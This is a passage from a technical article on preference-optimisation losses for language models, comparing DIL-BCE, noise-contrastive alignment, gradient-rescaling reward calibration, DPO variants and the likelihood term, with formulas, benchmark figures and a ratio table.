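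Density-ratio losses train the policy to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. DIL, a family of losses based on imitation learning, includes this version, which uses binary cross-entropy (BCE):

L_DIL-BCE = −log σ(ρ_w) − log σ(−ρ_l)

Its weights are σ(−ρ_w) for the chosen response and σ(ρ_l) for the rejected one, so as both responses become less likely, the first weight approaches 1 and the second approaches 0. Given enough data, the best log ratio for a response is the log of the ratio of how often it appears as chosen to how often it appears as rejected. If the rejected responses are distributed like samples from the reference model, the resulting policy reproduces the distribution of chosen responses. If each response appears only once, the best log ratio is not finite.

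Scoring responses separately doesn't guarantee that the chosen response stays likely. DIL-LSIF, another member of the family, weights the chosen response by exp(ρ_w), which shrinks as that response becomes less likely. In Chen's experiments, DIL-BCE kept d_w/d_l well inside the desired range, but on Qwen2.5-7B it averaged 43.7% over six benchmarks, below DPO (44.8%) and DIL-LSIF (45.1%).

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) starts from a guessing game. A response comes from either the optimal policy π* or the reference model, with equal chances, and a classifier has to guess which. The correct odds in favour of π* are

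w = exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

If the classifier uses π_θ/π_ref as its odds, the net upward push on ρ for responses sampled from the reference model is wσ(−ρ) − σ(ρ). This is zero when ρ = log w = r/β − log Z(x), which is the exactly calibrated log ratio and includes the log Z(x) term that Cal-DPO omits.

w is difficult to use because it depends on reward scores and on Z(x). A developer could estimate Z(x) from the two responses in a pair. If the reward gap is wide, w would then be nearly 2 for the chosen response and nearly 0 for the rejected one. The chosen response's target would be about log 2, or 0.69, which would roughly double its probability. This estimate is crude, but any response with a reference probability of up to one half can reach the target, whereas many short answers cannot reach Cal-DPO's target of 5.

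### Reward calibration by rescaling gradients

Chen and colleagues call their own remedy "reward calibration", but it has little in common with Cal-DPO's term. It doesn't give the implicit rewards any target. It wraps around an existing loss, leaves the value of that loss unchanged, and rescales the two gradients during each update so that

d_w/d_l = ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖

This is the midpoint of the desired range. It equals 1.5 in the coupling example, so the wrapper multiplies DPO's weight on the chosen response by 1.22 and its weight on the rejected one by 0.82. The chosen response's log-probability then rises by 0.8 instead of falling by 1, and the rejected one's falls by 1.2 instead of 4, so the margin grows by 2 instead of 3.

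Measuring full gradient lengths would take a lot of computation, so the wrapper measures them only in the output layer, or the last trainable adapter layers, and averages the ratios over recent steps. This takes only about 24 extra minutes on an 11-hour Mistral-7B run. But averaging fits the correction to typical pairs, so an unusual pair can still fall outside its own range.

The largest reported gain is hard to believe. On Mistral-7B, the wrapper raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3% to 36.4%. But without the wrapper, DPO scored exactly the same as DDRO, another density-ratio loss, on three of the six tests: 11.66% on MMLU-Pro, 29.12% on BBH and 22.70% on ARC. Two separately trained models would hardly ever agree to two decimals on three tests unless something had broken, for instance if both always picked the same option. DDRO also scored zero on the two mathematics tests.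 The wrapper may well have prevented a breakdown, which is useful, but the 12-point gain doesn't measure its advantage over a working DPO run. For the five losses that trained normally on Mistral-7B, the wrapper changed the average by −0.05 to +0.39 points.

The AlpacaEval 2 result for Pythia-2.8B is a better sign. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge, DPO with the wrapper had a 70.6% win rate against its baseline, while DIL-BCE, whose ratio was already in range, had a 51.4% win rate.

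### Levels, reward scores and lost margin

To help identify which losses fix a level, the table compares their ratios d_w/d_l at the start of training, after both responses have become less likely (log ratios of −2 and −4), and after both have become more likely (2 and 1). It uses β = 0.1 and the gradient lengths from the coupling example.

| Loss | Start | Both have fallen | Both have risen |
|---|---|---|---|
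| DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DPOP, λ = 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Likelihood term, α = 1, divided by 200 tokens | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| DPO-Shift, c = 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| MaPPO, score gap of 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 2 | 56 | 1.4 |
| KTO, equal weights | 1 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| DIL-BCE | 1 | 49 | 0.2 |
| DPO with Chen's wrapper | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Calibration term | 1 | 7 | 0.5 |

Only KTO, DIL-BCE and the calibration term favour the chosen response after likelihoods fall and the rejected one after they rise. The likelihood term, DPO-Shift, MaPPO and the wrapper apply about the same correction however far the likelihoods have drifted, so they may stop a fall without reversing an earlier one. DPOP and Bounded DPO protect against a fall but do little about a rise. Among the losses in the table, only the calibration term has a finite target for each response in a one-off pair, and its targets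 are often wrong. Noise-contrastive alignment has a better-founded target for the chosen response.

That better target requires reward scores, as do MaPPO and value-based calibration, a method from EMNLP 2024. The other remedies and Cal-DPO with fixed targets need only preference labels. Using reward scores doesn't guarantee that a loss controls the chosen response's likelihood, because it could use them only to set the margin between the chosen and rejected responses.

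Nearly every remedy narrows the margin. In Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia-410M runs, the margin was about 40% narrower with Gate-DPO than with DPO, and 46% narrower with the calibration term. At β = 0.1, DPO's margin of 14.45 corresponds to an 81% chance that the chosen response is preferred, and Gate-DPO's 8.48 corresponds to 70%. The narrower margin is worse only if the labels are reliable enough to justify 81%. For near-ties like the two printer answers, it is probably better.

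### Use in released models and training software

Developers of large released models have used the likelihood term. Cho and colleagues list the 2024 report on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B among the works that combine the term with DPO, and *AIPO* (2024) cites Meta's Llama 3 report as a precedent for using it.

*AIPO* describes a method for repeated rounds of preference training, and it includes the term in case rapid changes in the output distribution make training unstable. The log-probabilities of both responses had fallen quickly, but performance had kept improving, so the fall wasn't obviously harmful.

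The term can also be switched on with a single setting, `rpo_alpha`, in TRL, a widely used training library. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it to 1.0, with β = 0.1, and recommends it for reasoning tasks because "a model that can discriminate but not generate is useless at inference time." That overstates the problem, since plain DPO also improved Llama 2's mathematics in Pang's experiment, though by much less.
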